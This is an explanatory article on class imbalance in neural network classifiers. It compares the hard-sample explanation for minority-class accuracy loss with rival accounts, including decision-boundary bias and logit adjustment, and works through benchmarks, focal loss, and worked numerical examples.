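# Why minority classes lose accuracy in neural network classifiers: the hard-sample explanation and its rivals

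## What class imbalance does to a classifier, and how the loss is measured

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might identify the species in a photograph or label a bank transaction as fraud or not fraud. Neural networks learn to do this from labelled examples, which are rarely divided equally among the classes. This is called class imbalance. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) mentions medical data in which cancer cases are 1,000 times rarer than healthy ones. A network trained on such data usually recognises the common classes well and the rare ones badly, which is a problem because the rare class is often the one the classifier was built to find.

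A minority class has few training examples, and a majority class has many. Papers on image recognition also call these "tail" and "head" classes, after the shape of a chart that ranks classes by size. Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues note in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) that researchers now use "long tail" and "imbalance" more or less interchangeably. The imbalance ratio is the number of training examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest.

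### From an input to a predicted probability

Nearly all of a classification network serves to turn the input into features, a vector of a few dozen to a few thousand numbers. The last layer is much simpler. For each class $i$ it holds a weight vector $w_i$ and an offset $b_i$, and from the features $h$ it computes a raw score, the logit:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into predicted probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. With $C$ classes,

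$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

If a network's logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the predicted probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network predicts the first class. If that prediction is correct, the sample's confidence (the predicted probability of its true class) is 0.67, and its margin (the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the others) is 1. If the sample belongs to the second class, its confidence is 0.24 and its margin is −1. A negative margin always means an error. An input lies on the decision boundary when its two highest logits are equal. Most measures of how hard a sample is are based on its confidence or its margin.

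Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a sample of true class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 1.41 if the second is. (This "loss" is a training penalty, not a loss of accuracy.) The training algorithm, gradient descent, lowers the average loss over all samples, working on a small batch at a time. Differentiating the formula shows that each sample pushes its own class's logit up in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and every other class's logit down in proportion to that class's predicted probability. Each majority sample therefore pushes the minority classes' logits down slightly, and there are many majority samples. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) likewise notes that majority classes contribute more images, appear more often in batches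 and produce more gradients.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

On a test set of 95 healthy patients and 5 sick ones, a model that always answers "healthy" has an accuracy of 95%. Its recall, the share of a class's test samples that it classifies correctly, is 100% for the healthy class and 0% for the sick class. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall over the classes, is 50%, which is the expected score for random guessing.

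Real networks can come close to this caricature. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) removed 90% of the negative reviews from a balanced training set of film reviews, which gave an imbalance ratio of only 10. A standard network then misclassified 2.86% of positive reviews and 70.78% of negative ones, so recall was 97% and 29% respectively, and balanced accuracy was 63%. If the test set had had the same ten-to-one mix as the training set, the network's plain accuracy would have been just under 91%, almost exactly what it would have scored by calling every review positive.

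### How researchers build long-tailed benchmarks

To study imbalance under control, researchers usually start from a balanced dataset and throw training images away. The most common recipe comes from Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, who cut down two collections of tiny photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred), so that class sizes fall off exponentially. *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* (2026) writes the rule out. If the largest class has $N_0$ images and the imbalance ratio is $\rho$, then class $c$, counting from 0, keeps

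$$N_c = \mathrm{int}\left(N_0 \cdot \rho^{-c/(C-1)}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, this gives class sizes of 5,000, 2,997, 1,796, 1,077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10-LT, has 12,406 of the original 50,000 images.

Step imbalance is a cruder setup in which all majority classes have one size and all minority classes have another, for example five classes of 5,000 images and five of 500. Two numbers describe it, the imbalance ratio and the fraction of classes that are minority. Its advantage is that nobody has to choose a cutoff between majority and minority classes.

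*Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) introduced two larger long-tailed benchmarks, ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, by sampling a big photo collection and a collection of scenes so that class sizes follow a Pareto distribution, another steeply falling curve. iNaturalist 2018, also larger, is a set of species photographs that is naturally imbalanced because some species have more pictures than others.

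| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Largest class | Smallest class | Imbalance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 12,406 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 (other versions 10 to 200) |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | about 10,800 | 500 | 5 | 100 (other versions 10 to 200) |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 | 5 | 996 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |

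Papers often report accuracy both overall and on three groups of classes. *Learning from Neighbors* (2024) states the usual definition, in which "many-shot" classes have more than 100 training images, "medium-shot" classes have 20 to 100, and "few-shot" classes have fewer than 20.

The test sets stay balanced. ImageNet-LT, for instance, has 50 test images per class, as *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023) describes, so that majority and minority classes count equally. Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal on such a test set. Buda and colleagues add the practical reasons that scores on one fixed test set are easier to compare and that estimates for a class are more precise when it has more test cases.

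Testing on balanced data changes the class prior, the share of the data that belongs to a class. In CIFAR-10-LT the largest class makes up 40% of the training images and the smallest 0.4%, while each makes up 10% of the test set. What the members of a class look like stays the same, an assumption that Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, and Cao and colleagues build into their definitions of the problem.

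Suppose a photograph is ten times more typical of the smallest class than of the largest. The largest class is 100 times more common in the training data, so a network that has learned that data perfectly should predict the largest class, at odds of ten to one. On the balanced test set, it should predict the smallest class at the same odds. Some of the accuracy that minority classes lose on these benchmarks therefore comes from the change in class frequencies (the prior) between training and test, and correcting the logits for the prior can recover it. The size of this share matters a great deal for choosing between explanations of the loss.

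### How much accuracy the minority classes lose

Buda and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how class imbalance affects convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. They used three datasets of increasing difficulty: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST they tried imbalance ratios from 10 to 5,000, with one to nine of the ten classes in the minority, and repeated each setting 50 times with a fresh choice of minority classes, training 22,500 networks in all. On CIFAR-10 they trained 640 networks at ratios of 2, 10, 20 and 50. Each ImageNet network took five days to train, so they trained only 15.

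They mainly measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) rather than accuracy. For one class, the AUC is the chance that the network gives a random member of the class a higher score than a random non-member. They averaged it over classes and expressed it out of 100. They used the AUC because it does not depend on a threshold. When the prior is shifted, a network can tell two classes apart well and still have low accuracy because its threshold is in the wrong place.

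On ImageNet the AUC was 99.5 with balanced data and 99.4 with 100 minority classes at an imbalance ratio of 10. It fell to 96.3 with 800 minority classes at a ratio of 50, and to between 90.1 and 90.7 in three runs with 900 minority classes at a ratio of 100. This nine-point drop is large because the ImageNet test set has 49,950 images outside any given class. At an AUC of 99.5, about 250 of them score higher than an average member of the class, and at 90 about 5,000 do.

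The effect of imbalance on performance depended heavily on the task. Imbalance had to be roughly 100 times stronger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 to reduce performance by the same amount. When MNIST class sizes decreased linearly, even a ratio of 5,000 between the largest and smallest classes, which leaves one image in the smallest, made no significant difference.

Making a balanced dataset imbalanced also shrinks it, which could itself lower accuracy. Buda and colleagues' most imbalanced version of ImageNet had about a tenth of the original images, so the nine-point fall mixes the two effects. They argue from the smaller datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, that the class distribution matters in its own right. Oversampling, which repeats minority images until all classes are equally frequent, adds no new images, yet it improved the AUC in almost every case on those two datasets. It did not help on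 ImageNet at the extreme ratios. Undersampling, which discards majority images, sometimes beat plain training despite using less data. This seems the strongest evidence, since a shortage of data cannot explain why discarding data would help.

They also compared step imbalance, with half of the classes in the minority, against a linear decline in class size with the same ratio. The step version did much worse, although both datasets have the same total size. This comparison is less decisive because the step version has five classes of the smallest size and the linear version has only one. The result therefore doesn't show whether minority classes suffer from being outnumbered or from having few images in absolute terms.

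Test error shows the effect more directly. Cui and colleagues trained the same 32-layer network with ordinary cross-entropy at six imbalance ratios and measured its error on the balanced test sets:

| Imbalance ratio | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (balanced) | 6.61% | 29.07% |
| 10 | 13.61% | 44.29% |
| 20 | 17.77% | 48.86% |
| 50 | 25.19% | 56.15% |
| 100 | 29.64% | 61.68% |
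| 200 | 34.32% | 65.16% |

Shinde, Shrey and colleagues (2026) got similar figures in *Beyond Static Costs* when they reran the plain baseline at a ratio of 100, with errors of 28.68% and 59.64%. The caveat about dataset size applies here too, because the ratio-100 version of CIFAR-10 has a quarter of the original images.

Overall accuracy hides differences between classes. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026), using figures from earlier papers, reports that plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100 reaches 64.6% accuracy on many-shot classes, 36.9% on medium-shot classes, 11.9% on few-shot classes and 38.5% overall. Methods designed for imbalance narrow the gap without closing it. On ImageNet-LT, the method in *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), which also uses extra data augmentation, reaches 60.07% overall and 38.07% on the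 minority classes, where the best earlier method reached 32.73%.

### Perfect on the training set, poor on new samples

In much of the evidence, networks do learn to classify the minority-class training samples, even though these samples contribute little to the average loss. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained small fully connected networks on 30 two-class datasets from public repositories, with imbalance ratios from about 2 to 129. By the end of training, recall on the training samples was 100% for both classes. On test data, recall was generally lower for the minority class than for the majority class, and the gap tended to widen as the imbalance ratio increased.

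The figures for individual datasets are rough. One dataset has 281 samples, 7 of them in the minority class, and a fifth of the data was used for testing, so its minority recall rests on one or two samples. The pattern across 30 datasets is more trustworthy than any single result. The clearest exception is a network-intrusion dataset with an imbalance ratio of about 100, on which the classifier did equally well on both classes. Its two classes form well-separated clusters. Imbalance may do no harm when class overlap is low, meaning that samples of different classes look little alike.

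Larger networks fit their training data in the same way. Cao and colleagues restrict their theory to networks that classify every training example correctly, reasoning that modern networks have enough parameters to do so, and Choi and Seo likewise treat a perfect fit as the normal outcome for large networks. The problem to explain is therefore a failure to generalise. A network can classify all 50 of its training images of a rare class correctly and then misclassify most new ones.

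Researchers have offered four explanations. The hard-sample view is that the network treats minority samples like any other confusing sample, giving them predicted probabilities that are hard to separate from those of other classes. Another view is that the network separates the classes well enough but puts the decision boundary too close to the minority class, so new minority samples land on the wrong side. A third is that the majority classes dominate the early updates, so what the network learns about the minority afterwards is of poorer quality. The last is that the network memorises its few minority examples instead of learning what they have in common.

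## The view that minority classes are hard samples

Every class contains some samples that are harder to classify than others. When a network sees an ambiguous photograph, it divides most of the predicted probability between two or more classes, and a small change to the picture can change the prediction. The hard-sample view holds that minority samples are hard in much the same way, because the network has seen too few of them to separate their class from the others. In its strongest form, the view treats rarity as just one of the things that can make a sample hard. This implies that a training method that copes with hard samples will also cope with minority classes, without using the class sizes.

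Li, Liu and Wang (2018) come closest to stating this view outright in *Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector*, where they write that class imbalance "can be summarized to the imbalance in difficulty". But they studied object detection, in which a network locates objects in a picture and nearly all the regions it examines are background. For ordinary image classifiers, the view has no founding paper. It combines several lines of work whose authors mostly claimed less.

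Liu, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Self-paced Ensemble for Highly Imbalanced Massive Data Classification*, proposed "classification hardness" as a single quantity to cover imbalance, noisy data and class overlap. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, treat a shortage of data as one of several causes of hardness, along with the geometry of the class, so they can describe classes as hard even in balanced datasets.

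One explanation for why rarity might make a sample hard, which Pukowski and Osmani trace to Jo and Japkowicz, is that class imbalance does its damage by leaving small isolated clusters within classes. Suppose a class of dogs covers ten breeds. With 5,000 images, every breed has plenty of examples, but with 50, some breeds may have only one or two, which gives the classifier little to learn from. *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024) adds that sparse sampling often makes samples harder to learn, but how much harder depends on how complex the samples are.

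### How to measure hardness

Pukowski and Osmani illustrate two of the common measures with a photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10. A trained network gave it a predicted probability of 0.4974 for frog, 0.4875 for deer, and a combined 0.015 for the other eight classes.

| Measure | Definition | Hard samples have | The frog image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | $p_y$, the predicted probability of the true class | a low value | 0.497 |
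| Margin | $z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$ | a small or negative value | 0.020 |
| Area under the margin | the margin averaged over all training epochs | a small or negative value | needs the training history |
| Forgetting events | how often the network gets the sample right after one epoch and wrong after the next | a high count | needs the training history |
| Prediction entropy | $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ | a high value | 0.79 |

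Pukowski and Osmani define the margin on logits but calculate the frog's margin from probabilities, which gives 0.0099. Under softmax, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin on the logit scale is $\log(0.4974/0.4875)$, or about 0.02. Both values are close to zero, so the network was almost exactly undecided between the two classes.

Confidence alone doesn't distinguish this near tie from a more secure prediction. A second image could also have a confidence of 0.4974, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the nine other classes at 0.056 each. Its margin would be 2.19, so the prediction would be fairly secure. Confidence determines the margin in a two-class problem, but as the number of classes grows, the margin can vary more at the same confidence.

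*Collaborative Optimization of Multiclass Imbalanced Learning* (2025) combines both numbers in one formula, $H = (1 - p_y + \max_{j \neq y} p_j)/2$. This is the probability version of the margin, rescaled so that 0 means the model is certain and right, 1 means it is certain and wrong, and 0.5 means the true class ties with the most probable other class. The frog image scores 0.495.

Measures that use the training history can separate samples that look identical at the end of training. A sample with margins of 4, 5, 6 and 6 over four epochs and one with margins of −2, −1, 3 and 6 both finish at 6, but their areas under the margin are 5.25 and 1.5. This matters for minority classes because a large network often classifies every training sample correctly by the end. Pukowski and Osmani chose the area under the margin for their experiments, citing a benchmark in which it gave some of the most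 accurate and stable estimates.

Entropy has a different weakness in that it doesn't depend on the true label. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 and an even split among ten has 2.30, so the frog's 0.79 correctly indicates a nearly even split between two classes. But if the network had given the frog a probability of 0.99 for deer, the entropy would be close to zero and the image would count as easy. Some papers use "confidence" in a way that has the same problem. For example, *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023) uses it to mean the probability of whichever class the network predicts, right or wrong.

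Researchers also disagree about whether hardness is a property of the sample or depends on the model. Pukowski and Osmani call it an intrinsic property of the data that models can only estimate. Liu and colleagues define it relative to a particular trained classifier, as any error measure that can be summed over samples, such as cross-entropy. The hard-sample view of imbalance needs the relative definition, because the same photograph of a truck can be easy for a network trained on 5,000 trucks and hard for one trained on 50.

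### Focal loss

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) did the most to popularize the idea that focusing on hard samples could cure imbalance. The paper deals with one-stage detectors, which classify about 100,000 candidate regions of each image in a single pass. Only a few of these regions contain an object, so background regions can outnumber objects by 1,000 to 1 or more. Most background regions are easy to classify and each adds very little to the loss, but together they add more than the objects do.

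Lin and colleagues multiplied the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as confidence grows:

$$FL = -(1 - p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Focal loss multiplies each sample's cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. With $\gamma = 0$ it is ordinary cross-entropy. "Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" found that $\gamma = 2$ worked best. At that setting, a sample with $p = 0.9$ loses 99% of its weight, and any sample with $p$ below 0.5 keeps more than a quarter.

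Suppose that at some point in training a network gives 1,000 majority samples a confidence of 0.9 and 10 minority samples a confidence of 0.2:

| | Cross-entropy, per sample | Cross-entropy, total | Focal loss, per sample | Focal loss, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 majority samples at 0.9 | 0.105 | 105 | 0.00105 | 1.1 |
| 10 minority samples at 0.2 | 1.61 | 16 | 1.03 | 10.3 |

Consider 1,000 majority samples whose correct class the network predicts with probability 0.9, and ten minority samples for which that probability is 0.2. Under cross-entropy, the minority samples account for 13% of the loss, so the network can reduce the loss more by raising the majority samples from 0.9 towards 1. Under focal loss with a focusing parameter of 2, the minority share is 91%. The focal loss formula doesn't include class sizes. The minority share rises only because those samples have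 low predicted probabilities, and ten majority samples at 0.2 would be weighted the same way.

A result from Lin and colleagues' experiments supports the strong version of the view. They also weighted object regions by $\alpha$ and background regions by $1 - \alpha$, the usual correction for class frequency. With ordinary cross-entropy, the best $\alpha$ was 0.75, which weighted object regions three times as much as background regions. With an exponent of 2, the best $\alpha$ was 0.25, which weighted object regions a third as much. They explain that objects need less extra weight once easy background regions are down-weighted. Weighting by hardness had replaced weighting by frequency and slightly overcorrected, and detection scores also improved.

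Other results from the same experiments fit the view less well. Lin and colleagues took a trained detector, sampled about ten million background regions and 100,000 object regions, and measured how much of each group's loss came from its hardest regions. The hardest fifth of object regions accounted for roughly half of the object loss, and raising the exponent barely changed this. For background, raising the exponent to 2 concentrated the vast majority of the loss in a small fraction of regions. Focal loss therefore acted mostly within the majority class, by shifting the loss from the many easy background regions to the few confusing ones. Lin and colleagues describe its purpose as focusing training on hard negatives, which are majority-class samples.

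The detector also needed a correction for frequency before any weighting by hardness. A first attempt with plain cross-entropy and standard starting values diverged. Training worked once the offset of the last layer was set so that every region began with a 1% probability of containing an object. With that change and ordinary cross-entropy, the detector already reached an average precision (the standard detection score) of 30.2, against 34.0 with focal loss.

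Focal loss also suits object detection better than long-tailed classification. In detection, background is a single very large class, and most of its samples are easy. A long-tailed benchmark has many majority classes, whose samples are not necessarily easy. Focal loss may therefore not help there, and early reports were discouraging.

### Imbalance as a distribution of gradient sizes

Li, Liu and Wang started from the same problem in detection and made the reduction explicit. For a two-class decision, with $p$ the predicted probability of an object and $p^*$ equal to 1 for objects and 0 for background, they define

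$$g = |p - p^*|$$

The quantity $g$ is one minus the confidence in the correct class, which is also the size of the loss gradient with respect to the logit. The argument is that a correctly classified object has a small $g$ and contributes little to training, so its rarity is no reason to emphasise it. A misclassified sample has a large $g$ and deserves attention whatever its class. Most background regions are easy and most hard samples are objects, so the class imbalance appears as an imbalance in $g$. On this account, class labels add nothing useful for training beyond the distribution of $g$.

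Their remedy, the gradient harmonizing mechanism, gives each sample a weight that falls as more samples share its value of $g$. In the simple version, one cuts the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal bins. With $N$ samples in all, a sample in a bin that holds $R$ of them gets the weight

$$\beta = \frac{N}{R \cdot M}$$

With ten bins, the 1,000 majority samples in the earlier example all have $g = 0.1$ and share one bin, and the 10 minority samples have $g = 0.8$ and share another. The weights are 1,010/(1,000 × 10), or 0.101, for the majority and 1,010/(10 × 10), or 10.1, for the minority. Each minority sample therefore counts 100 times as much as each majority sample, the same ratio that reweighting by inverse class size would give, so hardness and rarity are interchangeable in this idealised case.

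The match holds only if each class stays in its own bin. If five of the minority samples improved to a confidence of 0.9, they would join the 1,000 majority samples and their weight would drop to about 0.1, while the weight of the other five would rise to about 20. A majority sample that fell to a confidence of 0.2 would get the minority's large weight. Both changes are desirable if hardness is the real problem, but if minority classes lose accuracy because they are outnumbered, the five improved samples should not lose weight, since their class is still short of data.

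Li, Liu and Wang also found that a fully trained detector has more very hard samples than moderately hard ones. They regard the very hard ones as outliers, whose gradients often point in a different direction from those of other samples, and warn that forcing the network to learn them tends to make it less accurate on the rest. Their method therefore slightly reduces the weight of the hardest samples, whereas focal loss leaves them at almost full weight.

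Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction for imbalanced data in general. In their scheme, a few "borderline" samples near the decision boundary deserve extra weight, while "noise" samples, which stay hard however long training lasts, can cause serious overfitting if the model has to learn them. The idea is difficult to apply to minority classes because a rare-class sample that the network places firmly on the wrong side of the boundary has the same large $g$ as a mislabelled photograph, so $g$ alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

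### Mining hard samples inside minority classes

Dong, Gong and Zhu used hardness and class size together in a method for recognising attributes of people in photographs, such as facial features and types of clothing, from data with imbalance ratios of up to 4,162. They introduced the method in *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2017) and developed it further in *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018).

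In each small batch of training images, the method defines the minority classes as the smallest classes that together make up at most half of the batch. It then looks for two kinds of hard sample for each minority class. Hard positives are images of that class that the network currently gives a low probability of belonging to it. Hard negatives are images of other classes that the network gives a high probability of belonging to it. Dong and colleagues expected the hard positives to help the network learn how far a sparsely sampled class extends, and the hard negatives to help it exclude similar images near the class boundary.

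An extra term in the loss, the class rectification loss, then compares images in threes. Each minority image serves as an anchor ($a$), paired with a hard positive ($+$) and a hard negative ($-$). With $p$ standing for the predicted probability of the minority class, the penalty for one such triplet is

$$\max\left(0,\; 0.5 + |p_a - p_+| - (p_a - p_-)\right)$$

If the anchor has a probability of 0.6, the hard positive 0.2 and the hard negative 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.8. If training brings these to 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1, the expression is negative and the penalty disappears. The method adds this penalty to ordinary cross-entropy and gives it more weight for more imbalanced attributes. Dong and colleagues also tried choosing hard samples by distance between features, but the version that used predicted probabilities worked better.

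Dong and colleagues left the majority classes out of the mining because they thought cross-entropy already modeled them well. Including those classes helped somewhat, but not enough to justify the extra computation. Leaving them out departs from the strong version of the view, which holds that imbalance is only a matter of hard samples. If that were true, a hard sample would need the same treatment in any class, and there would be no reason to count the samples in each class first. Their working assumption was closer to the idea that hard samples matter more when they come from minority classes.

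*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* later tried a similar approach, placing artificial samples between the typical features of a minority class and those of its hardest competitor. The samples were meant to support the boundary better than the few real images could, but they lowered accuracy on the minority classes. The hardest competitor of a minority sample is often a majority class, and the paper suggests that the artificial samples pulled the minority classes towards regions that majority images already dominated. Choosing the competing class at random reduced the damage, though only in a single run. The paper warns against conflating "hard" with "head-dominated", meaning dominated by the majority classes. A majority class may score highly on a minority image because the two look alike or because the network favours large classes everywhere,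 and a small margin does not show which.

### Why minority confidence comes out lower on average

*On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that the link between rarity and low confidence, assumed so far, follows from the arithmetic of training in a two-class problem.

The derivation uses only the offsets in the last layer. The offset $b_i$ adds directly to the logit of class $i$ for every sample, so the slope of the total loss with respect to $b_i$ is the sum of all the individual pushes on that logit: $-(1 - p_i)$ from each sample of class $i$ and $+p_i$ from every other sample. When training has settled at a minimum, the slope is zero, and therefore

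$$\sum_{n:\, y_n = i} \left(1 - p_i(x_n)\right) = \sum_{n:\, y_n \neq i} p_i(x_n)$$

With two classes, the probability that a majority sample gives to the minority class is one minus its own confidence. The total shortfall in confidence is thus the same for both classes. The minority has to spread that total over fewer samples, and dividing by the class sizes gives the balance equation

$$1 - \bar{p}_{\text{minority}} = \rho \left(1 - \bar{p}_{\text{majority}}\right)$$

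where $\rho$ is the imbalance ratio and the bars mark mean confidence over a class. At a ratio of 8 and a majority mean of 0.9, the minority shortfall is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the minority mean is 0.2. A network that is comfortably right about the majority must then be wrong about most of the minority.

| Imbalance ratio | Minority mean if majority mean is 0.9 | If it is 0.99 | If it is 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
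| 8 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 100 | impossible | 0 | 0.9 |

Li and colleagues checked the equation in two small simulations, one with a logistic regression and the other with a network with a single hidden layer. Both had 1,000 samples in one class and 10,000 in the other. Over 100 runs, the ratio between the two classes' mean shortfalls averaged 10.05 for the regression and 10.12 for the network; the predicted value was 10. When they weighted each class by the inverse of its size, the ratio fell to about 1, as the theory requires.

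With more than two classes, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so the exact relation between two means no longer holds. Rearranging the sums still shows that the predicted probabilities for class $i$, added up over the whole training set, must equal the number of samples in class $i$. In CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, the smallest class has 50 of the 12,406 images, so the probabilities the network assigns to it must total 50. If each of the other 12,356 images gives it just 0.001, they use up 12.4 of that total, and the mean confidence of the 50 images drops to 0.75. If the images outside the largest class also give that class 0.001 each, its mean confidence falls only to 0.9985, so a leak of probability that barely affects the largest class is enough to make the smallest look hard.

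The equation fixes the ratio between the shortfalls but not their size, which depends on how well the classes separate. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data and two simple classifiers, neither a neural network. As the imbalance ratio rose, the number of hard samples stayed constant when the two classes formed separate clouds of points but increased sharply when the clouds overlapped. So rarity seems to produce hard samples by amplifying existing confusion between the classes.

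A classifier that output the true class probabilities would also satisfy the balance equation. The true probability of the minority class can be low even for a minority sample, simply because the class is rare, so low confidence on minority samples does not prove that the network has learned the class badly.

The more serious limit is that the derivation applies only to training data. Li and colleagues extend it to new samples by assuming that the training set represents the true distribution well, which is doubtful for a class of 50 images and a network large enough to memorise them. When a network fits every training sample, as those of Mustapha and colleagues did, further training drives all confidences towards 1 and both sides of the balance equation towards zero. At a ratio of 10, a majority mean of 0.9999 then implies a minority mean of 0.999, which does not explain the gap on test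 data.

Some networks still make errors on the training set. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) reports settings in which minority classes had a higher training error than majority classes, so the balance equation can account for part of the problem there. But minority recall was also only about half as high on the test set as on the training set, while majority recall stayed high on both. The balance equation does not explain this drop in minority recall between training and test.

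### The confidence that networks give to minority samples

Forouzesh and Thiran directly tested whether making a class rarer makes its samples look hard. They sorted the 200 classes of the image dataset Tiny ImageNet into five levels of 40. Classes at level 0 kept all their images, and classes at each further level kept half as many as those at the level before, so classes at level 4 kept a sixteenth. After training, samples from the smaller classes had higher loss and lower confidence (the probability the network gives its predicted class). Forouzesh and Thiran compared the levels with an F-statistic, which is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them and is near 1 when the groups don't differ. It was 672 for loss and 1,519 for confidence.

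They also varied hardness while keeping every class the same size, by replacing some images with rotated or flipped copies of others. Classes with more varied images then had higher loss than classes full of near-duplicates (F-statistic of 234). Imbalance and variety thus affect the loss similarly, as one would expect if rarity is one of several causes of hardness. The experiment shows that making a class rare makes its samples look hard, but not that looking hard lowers their accuracy.

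When Forouzesh and Thiran deliberately mislabelled some images, loss rose and confidence fell, just as they did for rarer classes. To tell the cases apart, they measured how far each sample's features lay from the average features of its labelled class, midway through training. This distance grew with the rate of wrong labels but not with hardness. They attribute this to the features of hard samples moving closer together during training, which those of mislabelled samples need not do, because mislabelled samples don't resemble the rest of their labelled class. By this measure, samples from the rarest classes were no further from their class centre than samples from the largest classes, even though the network was less confident about them. This is some evidence against the idea that the features of minority samples are mixed in with those of other classes.

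Class averages can also hide differences between images. In *ELF*, Duggal, Freitas and colleagues (2020) plotted the confidence of individual CIFAR-10-LT images. As the hard-sample view predicts, confidence was low for many minority images and close to 1 for many majority images. But a "considerable proportion" of the minority images had a confidence of at least 0.9, and some majority images had 0.1 or below. If minority classes were hard in the sense that most of their samples were near a tie between classes, few minority images should have such high confidence.

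Duggal and colleagues concluded that training should adjust to how hard each image is. Their method attaches extra classifiers partway through the network. A training image leaves at the first classifier that labels it correctly with enough confidence. Its loss is summed over the classifiers it has passed, so hard images from any class accumulate more loss. Like Dong and colleagues, they treated rarity as something that hardness doesn't fully capture, and they kept a separate weight for class size.

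A low-confidence minority sample may also not be hard in the way the frog was. The network gave frog and deer similar confidence, but when a minority image has a confidence below 0.1 in a ten-class problem, some other class is usually well ahead and the network has picked the wrong class. *Solving The Long-Tailed Problem via Intra- and Inter-Category Balance* (2022) makes a related objection that measuring difficulty by loss ties it to sample size, so majority images tend to count as easy. A network that adds a little to every majority logit will lower its confidence in the correct class for every minority image, including images whose features it has separated well.

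## The view that the decision boundary is in the wrong place

If a network's only fault is that its majority-class logits are slightly too high, its features may be fine, and moving the decision boundary may be enough to recover the lost accuracy. On this view, the features separate minority images from majority ones well enough, but the network assigns doubtful images to majority classes because it has correctly learned that those classes are more common in its training data. This preference is wrong for a balanced test set, where all classes are equally common.

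This view is close to the standard account in the field. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) opens with a diagram in which the majority classes take up more of the feature space than the minority classes and the boundary favours them. Some papers call this boundary biased towards the majority, meaning that it favours those classes, while others call the same boundary biased towards the minority, meaning that it lies too close to them.

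### Removing the class prior with Bayes' rule

Write $\pi_y$ for the prior of class $y$ in the training data and $P(x \mid y)$ for the likelihood, which is how probable an input like $x$ is among members of class $y$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class once the input is known:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\, \pi_y}{P(x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so only the likelihood and the prior affect which class comes out on top.

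Suppose the majority class makes up 99% of the training data and the minority class 1%, and a new sample is 20 times likelier under the minority class. Multiplying each class's frequency by its relative likelihood gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the majority class and 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 for the minority class, so the probability of the minority class is 0.20/1.19, or about 0.17. The best possible classifier for this data would assign the sample to the majority class, and it would be right about 83% of the time on such samples if the class frequencies stayed the same. If the two classes were equally common, their frequencies would cancel, and the probability of the minority class would be 20/21, or about 0.95.

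Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, turn this into a correction for trained networks. Their target is the balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. The lowest possible balanced error comes from always choosing the class with the highest likelihood, and by Bayes' rule the likelihood is proportional to $P(y \mid x)/\pi_y$. A network trained with cross-entropy estimates $P(y \mid x)$, and its logits are the logarithms of those estimates up to a constant that all classes share. Dividing by the prior therefore means subtracting its logarithm from the logit:

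$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \left( z_y(x) - \log \pi_y \right)$$

Logit adjustment subtracts the log of each class's prior from that class's logit. In the example, the minority logit starts 1.6 below the majority logit. The adjustment adds 4.61 to the minority logit and 0.01 to the majority logit, so the minority logit ends up 3.0 above the majority logit, which is the logarithm of 20.

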